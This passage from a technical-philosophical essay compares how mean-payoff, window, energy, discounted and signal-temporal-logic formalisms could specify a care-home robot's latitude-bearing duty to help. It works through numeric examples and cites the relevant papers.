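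Weights therefore let large needs count for more, which frequency operators could not do, but they also make all kinds of help interchangeable. A resident who misses a hospital appointment gains nothing from the 26 pairs of glasses. Someone also has to choose the weights. Galvin's remark about a billionaire's $5 cheque suggests that a gift's weight should depend partly on how much the giver sacrifices, which would need a further scale.

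A large benefit affects the long-run average only if such benefits recur. The average is prefix-independent, so a single rescue does not change it, even with a weight of a million. On a finite record, the same rescue could outweigh everything else the robot did or failed to do.

### One average for each person

A single average doesn't depend on who receives the help. To protect each recipient, a specification can give each one a separate payoff at every step and set a minimum for each average. Najib illustrates this with two warehouse robots that carry large pallets from a left and a right loading bay, each serving a different production line. The robots must choose the same bay. If they don't, or if other traffic blocks the aisle, they spend a step in a recovery state. Each delivery adds 4 to the score of the line it serves, and each recovery step subtracts 1 from both scores.

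Suppose the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can. Every delivery then takes three steps: an attempt, a recovery and the delivery itself. If the robots alternate between the bays, a full cycle takes six steps, and each line scores 4 − 2 = 2, an average of 1/3. No strategy guarantees both lines an average above 1/3. Each delivery adds 4 to the combined score and the recovery before it subtracts 2, so the two averages can add up to at most 2/3.

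If the robots always serve the left bay, the left line averages 1 and the right line averages −1/3. The sum is again 2/3, so it does not distinguish this policy from the fair one. Requiring each line to average at least 1/3 rules this policy out.

With several recipients, the choice between lower and upper averages matters even more. Suppose Anna and Ben live in different wings of the care home and always have something for the robot to do. Each step in Anna's wing scores 1 for Anna, each step in Ben's scores 1 for Ben, and walking between the wings takes one step that scores nothing. The robot can give both residents an upper average of 1 by alternating between the wings and making each stay longer than all earlier steps combined, by a factor that keeps growing. Velner shows that an agent that can move freely between several routines, each of which meets one upper target, can meet all the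 targets by taking turns. To meet lower targets, the agent needs a mixture of routines that meets them all at once, and Anna's and Ben's lower averages cannot both exceed 1/2.

Even then, a resident may have to wait longer and longer. Each walk takes a step, so the robot can give both residents a lower average of 1/2 only by walking less and less often, for example by making each stay one step longer than the last. Velner's general construction uses the same method. A target of 0.45 for each resident would allow a regular timetable, with nine steps in each wing and one step for each walk, but would not require the robot to follow one.

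The problem also arises in practice. *Multiple Mean-Payoff Optimization under Local Stability Constraints* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) describes instability as a common fault of controllers that optimise several mean payoffs, where the averages within a finite window sliding along the run can be far from the long-run values.

### Requiring the average within a window

In *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013) proposed a stricter objective, window mean-payoff, which requires the average to reach the target within a bounded stretch. With a target of 0.3 and a maximum length of ten, every opportunity must begin a stretch of at most ten opportunities with a helping rate of at least 0.3.

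A window opens at each opportunity and closes once the rate of help since then reaches 0.3. It closes immediately if the robot helps, and otherwise stays open until later help makes up for the refusal. The robot may refuse seven times in a row if it then helps three times in a row. An eighth refusal in a row breaks the condition, just as it breaks the LTL formula that requires three acts of help in *every* ten consecutive opportunities.

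The window condition is slightly more lenient than that formula, however. Consider a robot that repeats this record for ever:

0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1

The first ten entries contain only one act of help, but the first window closes after three entries, at a rate of 1/3. The seven refusals that follow open new windows, and the last three entries close them in time.

Any trace that satisfies the window condition also meets the long-run target. Starting at the first opportunity and opening a new window each time one closes divides the trace into pieces of at most ten opportunities, each with a rate of at least 0.3. The robot with doubling blocks fails the condition whatever the maximum window length. After a block of L refusals, it must help at least 3L/7 times to close the window that opened at the start of the block, so as L grows, the window eventually exceeds any fixed maximum.

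The condition comes in several versions:

- In the direct version, every window must close within the stated length, from the first step onwards.
- In the prefix-independent version, this has to hold only from some point on, so ten years of neglect at the start again cost nothing.
- In the bounded version, some maximum length must exist for the run, but the specification doesn't name it.

The bounded version rules out ever-longer neglect, but a home could hardly rely on an unknown limit. Chatterjee and colleagues show that if an agent can satisfy this version at all in a finite game, it can do so with a window of (S − 1)(S × W + 1) steps, where S is the number of states and W is the largest payoff in absolute value. With 20 states and payoffs of 7 and −3, that is 2,679 steps. The direct version with a stated length comes closest to what the residents need, but it also leaves the robot the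 least latitude, since a robot that has just refused seven times must take the next three opportunities, however trivial.

A specification can combine two window targets, for example a helping rate of 0.1 in every possible run and 0.3 with probability 1. Gaba shows that an agent may be able to meet either target but not both. In his example, the agent can stay where it is and meet the lower target forever, or gamble on reaching a state that meets the higher one. Each failed gamble leaves a window open too long. To reach the better state with probability 1, the agent must keep gambling until it succeeds, but then it misses the lower target in the run where every gamble fails. If it gives up after a large number of attempts, it meets the lower target in every run and the higher one with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

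### Keeping a running balance

Another way to limit neglect is to set a minimum for the running score introduced for LTL, scaled here to +0.7 for each act of help and −0.3 for each refusal. The score starts at zero and must never fall below −3. Engineers call this an energy condition because the score resembles the charge in a battery. Steps without a need, such as those in an empty corridor, leave the score unchanged.

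Starting from a balance of zero, the robot may refuse at most ten times in a row, which takes the balance to exactly −3. On the sample record of ten opportunities, the balance never falls below −0.4.

The condition implies the long-run target. If the robot has taken h of n opportunities, its balance is

0.7h − 0.3(n − h) = h − 0.3n.

If this balance never falls below −3, the helping rate h/n never falls below 0.3 − 3/n, and 3/n vanishes as n grows. A long-run rate of 0.3 doesn't guarantee that the balance stays at or above −3. The Markov-chain robot that helps at random with probability 0.3 has that long-run rate with probability 1, but its balance fluctuates without limit in both directions and eventually falls below −3, also with probability 1. Unlike a mean payoff, a balance depends on everything that has happened so far, so neglect at the start of the run counts.

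With a single average, an agent that can guarantee the long-run target can also keep its balance above some floor, though perhaps one lower than −3. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this for games against an opponent and show that it fails with several averages. For example, if Anna and Ben each have a target of 1/2, every step the robot spends in Ben's wing lowers Anna's balance by 1/2. The robot can meet both targets only by making ever-longer stays in each wing, which eventually push both balances below any floor.

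A floor on the balance limits the size of the robot's debt, while a window limits how long the debt lasts. Suppose the robot refuses ten times and then repeats a cycle of three acts of help and seven refusals. Its balance then moves between −3 and −0.9 forever and never falls below the floor. But the robot never makes up for its early refusals, so the window that opened at the first opportunity never closes, and the direct window condition fails.

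A more serious weakness is that the robot can build up a balance by helping and use it later to refuse. If it takes its first 1,000 opportunities, its balance rises to 700, and it may then refuse 2,343 times in a row. The robot with doubling blocks also satisfies the condition. After n opportunities, at the end of a block of neglect, its balance is n/3 − 0.3n = n/30, so the balance stays positive even as the blocks of neglect get longer.

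A cap on the balance removes this loophole. If the cap is 3, help cannot raise the balance above that. A robot can then refuse at most twenty times in a row without violating the condition, because twenty refusals take the balance from 3 to −3. The doubling robot violates the condition at its 52nd opportunity, during the block of 32 refusals. Meeting the capped condition still guarantees the long-run target, because discarding credit can only make the condition harder to satisfy.

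The cap must discard surplus credit rather than forbid it. In *Average-energy games (full version)* (2015), the energy level must stay between a lower and an upper bound at all times, which suits a fuel tank or a battery. Applied to beneficence, a strict upper bound would forbid a robot with full credit from helping anyone. *Reachability Games with Relaxed Energy Constraints* (2019) also considers a "weak" upper bound, which corresponds to the cap used here.

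The trade-off is that help beyond the cap gives no extra freedom to refuse later. Someone who has cared for others for years may rest no longer than someone who has done a few favours this week. Whether that is a fault depends on whether past help should excuse present refusals at all.

When needs are weighted, the cap also limits how far one large benefit can offset small refusals. A hospital trip of size 60 would add 42 to an uncapped balance, but with the cap it can raise the balance only from −3 to 3, enough for twenty small refusals. Refusing a need of size w still lowers the balance by 0.3w, so the robot can never refuse a need larger than 20, even with full credit. This makes large needs strictly obligatory without a separate formula for emergencies, and still leaves the robot some choice about small ones.

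The capped condition can demand too much when several large needs arise at once. The rescuer who can save only two of the three people on the rocks wrongs nobody. But if each rescue has a size of 100, leaving the third person subtracts 30 and violates the condition, regardless of the credit from the first two rescues. To avoid this, the specification would have to treat the three needs as a single opportunity and count saving two people as taking it in full.

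## What changes when later help counts for less?

No finite stretch of an infinite run affects its long-run average. A discounted sum counts each step slightly less than the one before, so the early steps have a fixed share of the total weight. Neglect at the start of a run therefore lowers the score, but people's needs count for less the later they arise.

### The discounted sum and the discounted average

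Suppose the steps of a trace have payoffs x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and let λ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted sum is

x₀ + λx₁ + λ²x₂ + λ³x₃ + …

With λ = 0.9, the first payoff counts in full, the second at 90% and the third at 81%. The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 in this case. Dohmen and Trivedi (2021), in *Discounting the Past*, note that multiplying the sum by 1 − λ turns it into a weighted average that favours early payoffs. For a record of ones and zeros, this discounted average lies between 0 and 1, so the care home can compare it with its target of 0.3. (Whether some sequence of payoffs hits a given discounted sum exactly is a harder question, which *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) describes as open.)

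Take a record that contains only opportunities. A robot that helps at the first four and never again has a discounted average of

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 0.34,

and meets the target. A robot that refuses the first twelve and helps at every later opportunity scores 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, and fails. The first robot has helped four times in its whole existence, while the second has refused only twelve times.

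The order of events matters even when the long-run rate is the same. A robot that repeats a cycle of three acts of help followed by seven refusals scores 0.42. If the seven refusals come first in each cycle, it scores 0.20.

### Permanent release

After its fourth act of help, the first robot's discounted average can never fall below 0.34. From the fifth opportunity onwards, the robot could adopt the policy that Kant's argument rules out, never helping anyone, and still meet the target. The discounted average leaves room for single refusals, since even refusing the first opportunity lowers it by only 0.1, but it also permits unlimited neglect once the agent has done enough. After twelve refusals, the second robot cannot reach the target however much it helps, so the target gives it no reason to reform.

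Help for people who arrive late hardly counts. All the opportunities after the fiftieth together carry 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the total weight. At a hundred opportunities a day, whether a resident who moves in on the second day gets help has no noticeable effect on the score. Even a hospital trip with a weight of 60 adds less at the fortieth opportunity than a pair of glasses with a weight of 1 adds at the first.

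The same thing happens when the home measures each resident's share of the help. In *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) consider an arbiter that grants a resource to one of two clients at each step. Under a discounted average, an arbiter that favours one client early must compensate the other later, but may no longer be able to. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that serves Anna seven times before it serves Ben can no longer give Ben half of the discounted total, because the remaining steps carry only 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 of the total weight.

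Empty corridors cause a further difficulty if the discount applies at every step of the log. Suppose the robot keeps the earlier scores of 0.7 for helping, −0.3 for refusing and 0 for empty steps, and their discounted sum must be at least 0. On a record of opportunities alone, this is the same as requiring a discounted average of at least 0.3. In a full log, one act of help makes up for one refusal only if it comes within eight steps. If a quiet night separates the two, the help comes too late, even though the robot refused nobody in between.

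Henzinger and colleagues also compute the discounted sum from every position in the record, so that each position has its own score. This suggests requiring a discounted average of at least 0.3 from every opportunity onward. Helping at the first four opportunities then no longer frees the robot from helping later, because the score at the fifth doesn't include them. The robot may refuse at most eleven times in a row, and after eleven refusals it must take nearly all of the next thirty opportunities. The requirement also guarantees a long-run helping rate of at least 0.3, since the mean of these scores over a long record is almost exactly the helping rate. It works like a window condition, except that later opportunities count for gradually less instead of being cut off at a fixed point.

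### A robot that may not serve for long

The discount factor can represent the probability that the robot stays in service after each opportunity to help, rather than a view about whose needs matter. Dohmen and Trivedi mention a standard interpretation in which the process halts at each step with probability 1 − λ. If the home withdraws the robot with probability 0.1 after each opportunity, the robot reaches its second opportunity with probability 0.9 and its third with probability 0.81. The discounted sum is then the expected number of acts of help before withdrawal. Since the expected number of opportunities is 10, the discounted average is expected help divided by expected opportunities.

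This is a good reason to discount, but it doesn't prevent front-loading. If the home expects the robot to serve for five years at a hundred opportunities a day, the matching discount factor is 1 − 1/182,500, and the robot can meet the target by helping everyone for about 21 months and then nobody.

Like an expected helping rate, this expected value can hide neglect in individual runs. With the factor back at 0.9, a robot that refuses its first eleven opportunities and then always helps scores 0.31 and passes. But in about 69% of runs, the home withdraws the robot before its twelfth opportunity, so it never helps anyone.

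In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit objects more generally to this defence that if later effects are less likely, we should discount them for being less likely, not for being later, because probability need not fall at a constant rate over time. If the home has leased the robot for exactly five years, for instance, every opportunity in those five years should have the same weight and later ones none.

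### Does it matter when someone needs help?

If the factor is not a probability, it expresses pure time preference, which favours earlier benefits just because they come earlier. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save, and called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Parfit agrees that timing is morally neutral in itself, and compares it to distance, since nobody proposes to care less about distant people at a fixed percentage per yard. He argues that the good reasons for caring less about remote effects all concern other things that only roughly correlate with time, such as probability or the greater wealth of our successors.

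Of the reasons for a discount, kinship comes closest to supporting one. Parfit allows that we may care more about our children than our grandchildren, but thinks this discount should level off, because the fifteenth generation has no better claim on us than the sixteenth. Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, answers Parfit's objections and defends a form of discounting for kinship, especially in decisions that concern the global community as a whole. The argument has little bearing on the care-home robot, which has no closer ties to this year's residents than to next year's.

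Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the stronger view that nearness in time itself strengthens the duty to save people. In his main example, someone can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked would stop the first.

Even Lloyd rejects a constant discount factor, because it would rank saving one person today above saving a billion people far enough in the future. With a factor of 0.9 per opportunity, this happens at the robot's 198th opportunity, on its second day. Lloyd concludes that the weight of later lives must level off somewhere above zero. He accepts that an agent's priorities may then reverse as time passes. Ramsey used a constant rate to avoid this problem in the part of his analysis that includes discounting.

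Using weights that level off above zero would still not make the discounted average a good measure of the duty. Over an infinite record these weights add up to infinity, so the extra weight on early opportunities becomes negligible and the weighted average approaches the plain long-run average.

### As the factor approaches 1

A factor closer to 1 spreads the weight over more of the record. For these four robots, the discounted average then approaches the long-run average:

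| Record | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps four times, then never | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Refuses twelve times, then always helps | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Repeats three acts of help, then seven refusals | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.301 | 0.3 |
| Repeats seven refusals, then three acts of help | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.299 | 0.3 |

This holds for any bounded payoffs whose running average settles at some value. Conversely, if the discounted average of bounded payoffs settles as λ approaches 1, the running average settles at the same value. For the robot whose blocks of help and neglect keep doubling in length, neither average settles.

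When an agent acts against an opponent, discounted and long-run averages are compared by the best score the agent can guarantee from each starting state. In *On Uniform Tauberian Theorems for Dynamic Games*, Khlopin (2014) proves that if these guaranteed scores converge uniformly for one kind of average, they converge to the same limit for the other. Uniform convergence means that a single discount factor, or a single length of record, brings the scores close to the limit from every starting state. In *Tauberian theorem for value functions* (2016), Khlopin derives the result from the dynamic programming principle, which relates the value of a state to the payoffs up to some later time and the value of the state reached then. The proof needs no assumptions about the players' strategies.

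Raising the discount factor increases the number of initial acts of help the robot needs for release, but release remains possible at any factor below 1. The robot needs 4 initial acts at a factor of 0.9, 36 at 0.99 and 357 at 0.999.

A theorem about welfare over infinitely many generations explains why it is hard to improve on the discounted and long-run averages. *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) shows that no numerical measure of such welfare can satisfy two conditions at once. The measure must rise if one generation becomes better off and none becomes worse off, and it must treat all generations equally, so that swapping two of them changes nothing. Applied to records of help, the discounted average meets only the first condition, because every additional act of help raises it, and the long-run average meets only the second.

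A compromise between the two averages would also be harder to work with. *On Memoryless Quantitative Objectives* (2011) considers a broad class of infinite weighted averages and finds that essentially only two, the mean payoff and the discounted sum, always let an agent do its best by looking only at the current state.

### Counting the delay from the moment of need

Urgency is a better reason to prefer sooner help. A resident who has fallen is worse off after an hour on the floor than after a minute. But a discounted sum measures delay from the start of the run rather than from the fall.

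*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) adds discounting to the temporal operators. A discounting function η assigns a weight to each length of delay, and the weights decrease towards zero as the delay grows, as in 0.9ⁱ or 1/(i + 1) for a delay of i steps. A formula then has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The value of F_η help is η(i), where i is the number of steps until the robot first helps. With η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, help after three steps has value 0.729, and help that never comes has value 0. The ordinary "always" operator takes the lowest value at any position.

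The formula G(fall → F_η help) therefore measures the longest wait after any fall. If its value must be at least 0.5, help must arrive within six steps, whether the fall happens on the robot's first day or in its tenth year. This discounting favours faster help without giving more weight to people who fall earlier. With a label for each resident, the formula can also require that the help go to the person who fell. It is too strict for ordinary needs, because the robot must still respond to every one of them.

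GF_η help is more suitable for those. On a record of opportunities, its value depends on the longest run of refusals. The robot that helps only at opportunities 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies GF help, but its value for GF_η help is 0 because its gaps grow without limit. Requiring a value above zero therefore rules out ever-longer gaps without setting a maximum. Almagor and colleagues observe that, for formulas of this form, no LTL formula can express this requirement.

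The discounted value does not measure how much the robot helps, because Almagor and colleagues define discounting without accumulation. The value reflects a single wait, and further acts of help add nothing to it. Requiring a value of at least 0.3 allows eleven refusals in a row, so a robot that helps at every twelfth opportunity passes with a helping rate of about 8%.

Discounting the "always" operator again makes early help count for more than later help. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, explain that a violation in the far future then lowers the value only slightly. If the robot helps four times and then refuses, G_η help has the value 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, the same as the discounted average of a robot that stops helping for good at that point. Nakagawa and Hasuo call the time beyond which nothing can change whether a formula reaches its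 threshold the "event horizon". Such a horizon makes verification easier, but here it also means that helping or refusing anyone whose need arises after the fourth opportunity cannot change the result.

### Weighting recent conduct most

A supervisor who reviews the robot may care more about last week than about last year. Dohmen and Trivedi study this reversal, past-discounting, in which the most recent payoff counts in full and older ones count for less:

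xₙ + γxₙ₋₁ + γ²xₙ₋₂ + … + γⁿx₀

The discount factor γ has been compared to the rate at which an evaluator "forgets or forgives". With γ = 0.9, multiplying the discounted sum by 0.1 gives a score between 0 and 1 that is easy to update. Each refusal lowers the score by a tenth of its current value, and each act of help closes a tenth of the gap between the score and 1.

A robot that has neglected everyone for ten years has a score of 0, and four acts of help raise it to 0.34. This leniency is partly justified if the duty governs an agent's policy, because recent conduct is better evidence of the present policy than old conduct is. But four small favours are weak evidence that the policy has changed, and they do nothing for the people the robot neglected. Past help loses weight in the same way. If a robot has always helped, its score falls below 0.3 at the twelfth consecutive refusal, whether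 it has served for a month or for thirty years.

The score usually keeps changing, so a requirement on an infinite run must specify how to combine its values. Dohmen and Trivedi consider several possibilities. The long-run average of the scores is a constant multiple of the ordinary mean payoff, and their discounted sum is a constant multiple of the ordinary discounted sum, so both have the same faults as those measures. The lower limit of the scores, however, is 0 for the robot with doubling blocks, because each longer block of neglect takes the score closer to zero. This robot therefore fails, although its long-run average meets the target. Neglect at the start of the run still has no effect on the lower limit.

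Early neglect would count if the robot's score had to be at least 0.3 at every moment after a grace period for building up the score. But this is stricter than requiring a long-run rate of 0.3. The robot that alternates three acts of help with seven refusals has exactly that rate, while its score varies between 0.20 and 0.42.

The home also cannot set separately how long neglect and help affect the score, because γ controls both. At γ = 0.99, a robot with a score of 0 needs 36 acts of help to reach the target, but one with a perfect record may refuse 119 times in a row without falling below it.

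## What does robustness in signal temporal logic measure?

The formalisms so far treat help as a series of separate events. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary over time, such as a car's speed or a patient's blood glucose. It gives each formula a verdict of true or false and also a number, called its robustness. The size of this number measures how far the signal could shift before the verdict changed. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) describes it as "how well the trace satisfies" the formula, which makes this margin sound like a measure of how well the robot does its duty.

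### The rules

Let *h* be the hours of help the robot gives each week, with weeks numbered from 0. The basic formulas of STL, called predicates, compare the signal with a fixed value, as in h ≥ 1. STL combines these predicates using the operators of LTL and attaches an interval to each temporal operator. The formula G_[0,9](h ≥ 1) requires at least an hour of help in each of the first ten weeks, while F_[0,9](h ≥ 1) requires it in at least one of them.

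A weekly minimum lets the robot choose whom it helps and on which day, but it also requires an hour of help in a week when nobody needs any. A predicate that combines two signals can avoid this. If *n* is the number of hours of help that residents needed, h − 0.3n ≥ 0 requires the robot to give at least 30% of those hours. The examples below use the simpler h ≥ 1.

Robustness follows the structure of the formula. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, set out the usual rules, which for the robot are:

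| Formula | Robustness at week t |
|---|---|
| h ≥ c | h(t) − c |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G_[a,b] φ | the lowest value of φ from week t + a to week t + b |
| F_[a,b] φ | the highest value of φ from week t + a to week t + b |

The robustness of φ U_[a,b] ψ is the highest score of any week in the interval. A week's score is the value of ψ in that week or the lowest value of φ before it, whichever is smaller.

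The signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Authors differ on how to treat zero. In the robot's case, exactly one hour of help gives a margin of zero and meets the minimum. If the hours in each week change by less than the absolute value of the robustness, the verdict stays the same.

Engineers want this guarantee because their models only approximate real systems. They also use robustness to search for faults. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, describe programs that vary the inputs to a simulated car until its behaviour violates a specification. Robustness can guide this search because a falling value shows that the inputs are getting closer to causing a violation, which a verdict of "true" would not show.

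### One week decides the score

Four records show what the number leaves out:

| Hours of help in ten weeks | G_[0,9](h ≥ 1) | F_[0,9](h ≥ 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in every week | 4 | 4 |
| 5 in nine weeks, 0 in one | −1 | 4 |
| 5 in one week, 0 in nine | −1 | 4 |
| 0 in every week | −1 | −1 |

For "always", nine generous weeks and one empty week score the same as ten empty weeks. Adding one hour to every week would bring either record up to the required minimum, so the two are equally far from satisfying the formula. For "eventually", nine empty weeks don't lower the score if one week is generous. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, call this effect masking. They also criticize "locality", meaning that the signal's value at a single moment determines the whole score.

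The minimum is useful when help must reach several people. Suppose the home logs Anna's and Ben's hours separately and requires an hour a week for each. The robustness is then the lowest weekly total for either resident, minus one hour. If Ben's worst week is lower than Anna's, extra help for Anna can't raise the robustness.

Minima and maxima also make the score hard to optimise, because most small changes to the signal don't change it. Gilpin and colleagues replace them with smooth functions that every value affects slightly. These functions never exceed the true minimum or maximum, so a positive score still guarantees that the signal satisfies the formula. An older approximation overestimates the maximum and can give a positive score to a signal that violates the formula. The smoothed score is easier to optimise, but it still approximates the margin in the single week that determines the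 exact score.

### Scores that take in more of the record

Akazaki and Hasuo added averaged operators to STL and called the result AvSTL. One of their examples is an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Ordinary robustness does not distinguish an airbag that takes 1 millisecond from one that takes 9.99. The averaged "eventually" does, because it averages the best margins reached by every possible deadline up to 10 milliseconds, counting negative margins as 0. If the signal is −1 before the airbag operates and 1 afterwards, the fast airbag scores 0.9 and the slow one 0.001.

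For the robot, this operator gives a higher score when help comes earlier. A single five-hour week scores 4 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes last. But a five-hour first week scores as much as ten five-hour weeks, because the best margin so far is already 4 after the first week.

AvSTL keeps separate positive and negative scores because surpluses would cancel shortfalls in a single average. If the duty requires at least one hour of help every week, nine weeks of five hours and one empty week give a mean margin of (9 × 4 − 1) ÷ 10 = 3.5. This average is positive even though the empty week violates "always".

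Cumulative robustness adds up margins. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a signal must lie between 1 and 3 at some time within ten steps. Two signals have an ordinary robustness of 1, but one reaches the range sooner and stays longer. Its positive cumulative score is 7.5, against 2.5 for the other. The paper also reports tests of controllers on a simulated system with random disturbances. The controller that maximised the cumulative score satisfied its specification with a probability of about 45%, compared with 10.5% for the one that maximised ordinary robustness.

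For the robot, the cumulative score for "eventually" is 4 with one five-hour week and 40 with ten such weeks. The score rises with both the number of weeks and the hours in each, so four two-hour weeks score the same as one five-hour week. It does not help with "always", because the positive score is above zero only when ordinary robustness is. A record with one empty week and a record with ten empty weeks both get a positive score of 0.

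The average-based robustness of Mehdipour and colleagues does give those two records different scores. It first scales every signal to lie between −1 and 1. If "always" fails, its score is the average shortfall over the interval, with moments that meet the requirement counted as zero. If "always" holds, its score is based on a geometric mean, which a single narrow margin lowers more than it would lower an ordinary mean. The rules for "eventually" are reversed, with an average used when it holds and a geometric mean when it fails.

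Suppose the home scales the robot's hours by dividing by 10. The score for one week is half the difference between the scaled hours and the scaled minimum, so an empty week, with no hours, scores ½ × (0 − 0.1) = −0.05. Over ten weeks, "always" scores −0.005 if one week is empty and −0.05 if all ten are.

None of these scores changes the formula's truth conditions. One empty week still violates "always", even if the violation is scored as mild, and one good week still satisfies "eventually". A formula for a duty with latitude has to be true of a robot that takes some weeks off and false of one that takes off too many, so the counting must happen inside the formula.

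### Counting inside the formula

Engineers already do this kind of counting with convolution, which multiplies the signal in a sliding window by a set of weights, called a kernel, and adds up the results. *Temporal Logic as Filtering* (2015) describes how to use it to count a neuron's impulses in a recording.

*Signal Convolution Logic* (Silvetti, Nenzi and colleagues, 2018) introduces SCL, a temporal logic with a convolution operator. The operator ⟨k, p⟩φ requires φ to hold for at least a share p of a time window, with the moments weighted by the kernel k. With a flat kernel, which weights all moments equally, a ten-week window and p = 0.3, the operator can require the robot to reach its weekly minimum at least 30% of the time. A rising kernel would give more weight to the later weeks.

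One test of SCL used a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and pumps insulin. Meal plans were sampled at random to find the worst violation of an upper glucose limit of 180 mg/dL. The worst case by STL robustness rose 98 mg/dL above the limit and stayed above it for 118 minutes. The worst case by SCL robustness rose only 49 mg/dL above the limit but stayed above it for 171 minutes. The second violation is closer to what matters in the care home. No week can fall more than an hour short of a one-hour minimum, so serious neglect shows in the number of weeks that fall short.

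Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, pursue the same aim without kernels. In their logic, CT-STL, time advances in equal steps, and C^τ_I φ requires φ to hold at τ or more steps of the interval I. The formula C³_[0,9](h ≥ 1) therefore requires at least three weeks out of ten with an hour of help. Here is a record that satisfies it:

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
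|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Margin | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The robustness of C^τ is the τ-th largest margin in the window. In descending order, the margins here are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and then six values of −1, so the third largest is 1. If every week lost slightly less than an hour of help, weeks 1, 3 and 6 would still meet the minimum. If every week lost slightly more, only weeks 1 and 6 would. (Chen and colleagues make a slip in one of their own examples: they give the fourth largest of 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4 as 4, but it is 3.)

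This operator becomes "eventually" at τ = 1, where the robustness is the largest margin, and "always" at τ = 10, where it is the smallest. For continuous time, SCL with a flat kernel has much the same score, which is the highest level that the margin exceeds for the required share of the window.

Even here, the robustness measures only how far the third-best week exceeded the minimum, not how often the robot met it. A robot with three five-hour weeks and a robot with nine both score 4. The choice of τ sets the required frequency.

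To cover a whole year, the home can write G_[0,42] C³_[0,9](h ≥ 1), which applies the requirement to every ten consecutive weeks out of 52. Like the window formula in LTL, it allows a week off but not eight in a row.

### Bounds on an unfinished record

Halfway through a ten-week window, we can't know its final robustness, but we can calculate the highest and lowest values it could still take. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) compute these bounds in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*. They assign every future step the full range of values the signal could take, then apply the usual rules to the lower and upper ends separately.

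Suppose the robot can give at most ten hours of help in a week, so every future margin lies between −1 and 9. After the first six weeks of the record above, the robustness of C³_[0,9](h ≥ 1) could still be anywhere from −1 to 9. The three hours in week 6 raise the lower bound to 1, so the robot has met the requirement even if it helps nobody in the remaining three weeks. For G_[0,9](h ≥ 1), both bounds are −1 as soon as week 0 is over.

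A monitor can report "true" once the lower bound is positive and "false" once the upper bound is negative. Until then its verdict is "unknown", as in the monitors that *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes. Deshmukh and colleagues used the bounds to stop simulations early, which saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments on car models and an automatic grader for an online course.

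Chen and colleagues extended the bounds to the operator C and tried them on two simulated systems. The first was a microgrid, a small power network, in which they could trigger short circuits. An industry standard lets the voltage exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. It allows more time for smaller excesses, but the voltage may never exceed twice the nominal peak. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, at most 16 of the 600,000 steps in a minute may exceed the 1.7 level.

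In one trace with two short circuits, the monitor detected a violation after 0.072 seconds. A trace without a violation had to run almost to the end, since a few bad steps could still break the limit. Over 100 one-minute traces, early stopping cut the simulation time for the full requirement from 5,370 seconds to 2,975. Monitoring took about 200 seconds.

The second system was another artificial pancreas, with a glucose reading every five minutes for 24 hours. Glucose had to be below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the day, above 180 mg/dL for less than 25%, and between these limits for at least 70%. One simulated patient had three periods of high glucose, lasting 170, 130 and 80 minutes. Their total of 380 minutes exceeded the 25% limit, which is 360 minutes, and the monitor detected this at about 20:55.

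In this study, early stopping saved a reported 17.5% of the simulation time on average. But the simulations were so fast that monitoring took more time than it saved. For the three limits together, early stopping reduced the simulation time for 100 traces from 11.6 seconds to 10.1, while monitoring took 92 seconds. The early warning would be more useful with a real patient, whose data arrive only in real time.

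### Could STL already count?

Chen and colleagues claim that neither STL nor any other temporal logic they know of can express such cumulative requirements. The claim about other logics conflicts with their own review of earlier work, where they grant that SCL can express them with a suitable kernel. Years earlier, *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* had also introduced an operator for counting events within a time interval.

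The claim about STL appears to be wrong too, at least for the discrete time the paper uses. F_[4,4] φ is true exactly when φ holds four steps from now, and the paper's syntax does not exclude such single-step intervals. A formula can therefore refer to each week separately, so the enumeration that works in LTL also works in STL, with one clause for each of the 120 choices of three good weeks, joined by "or".

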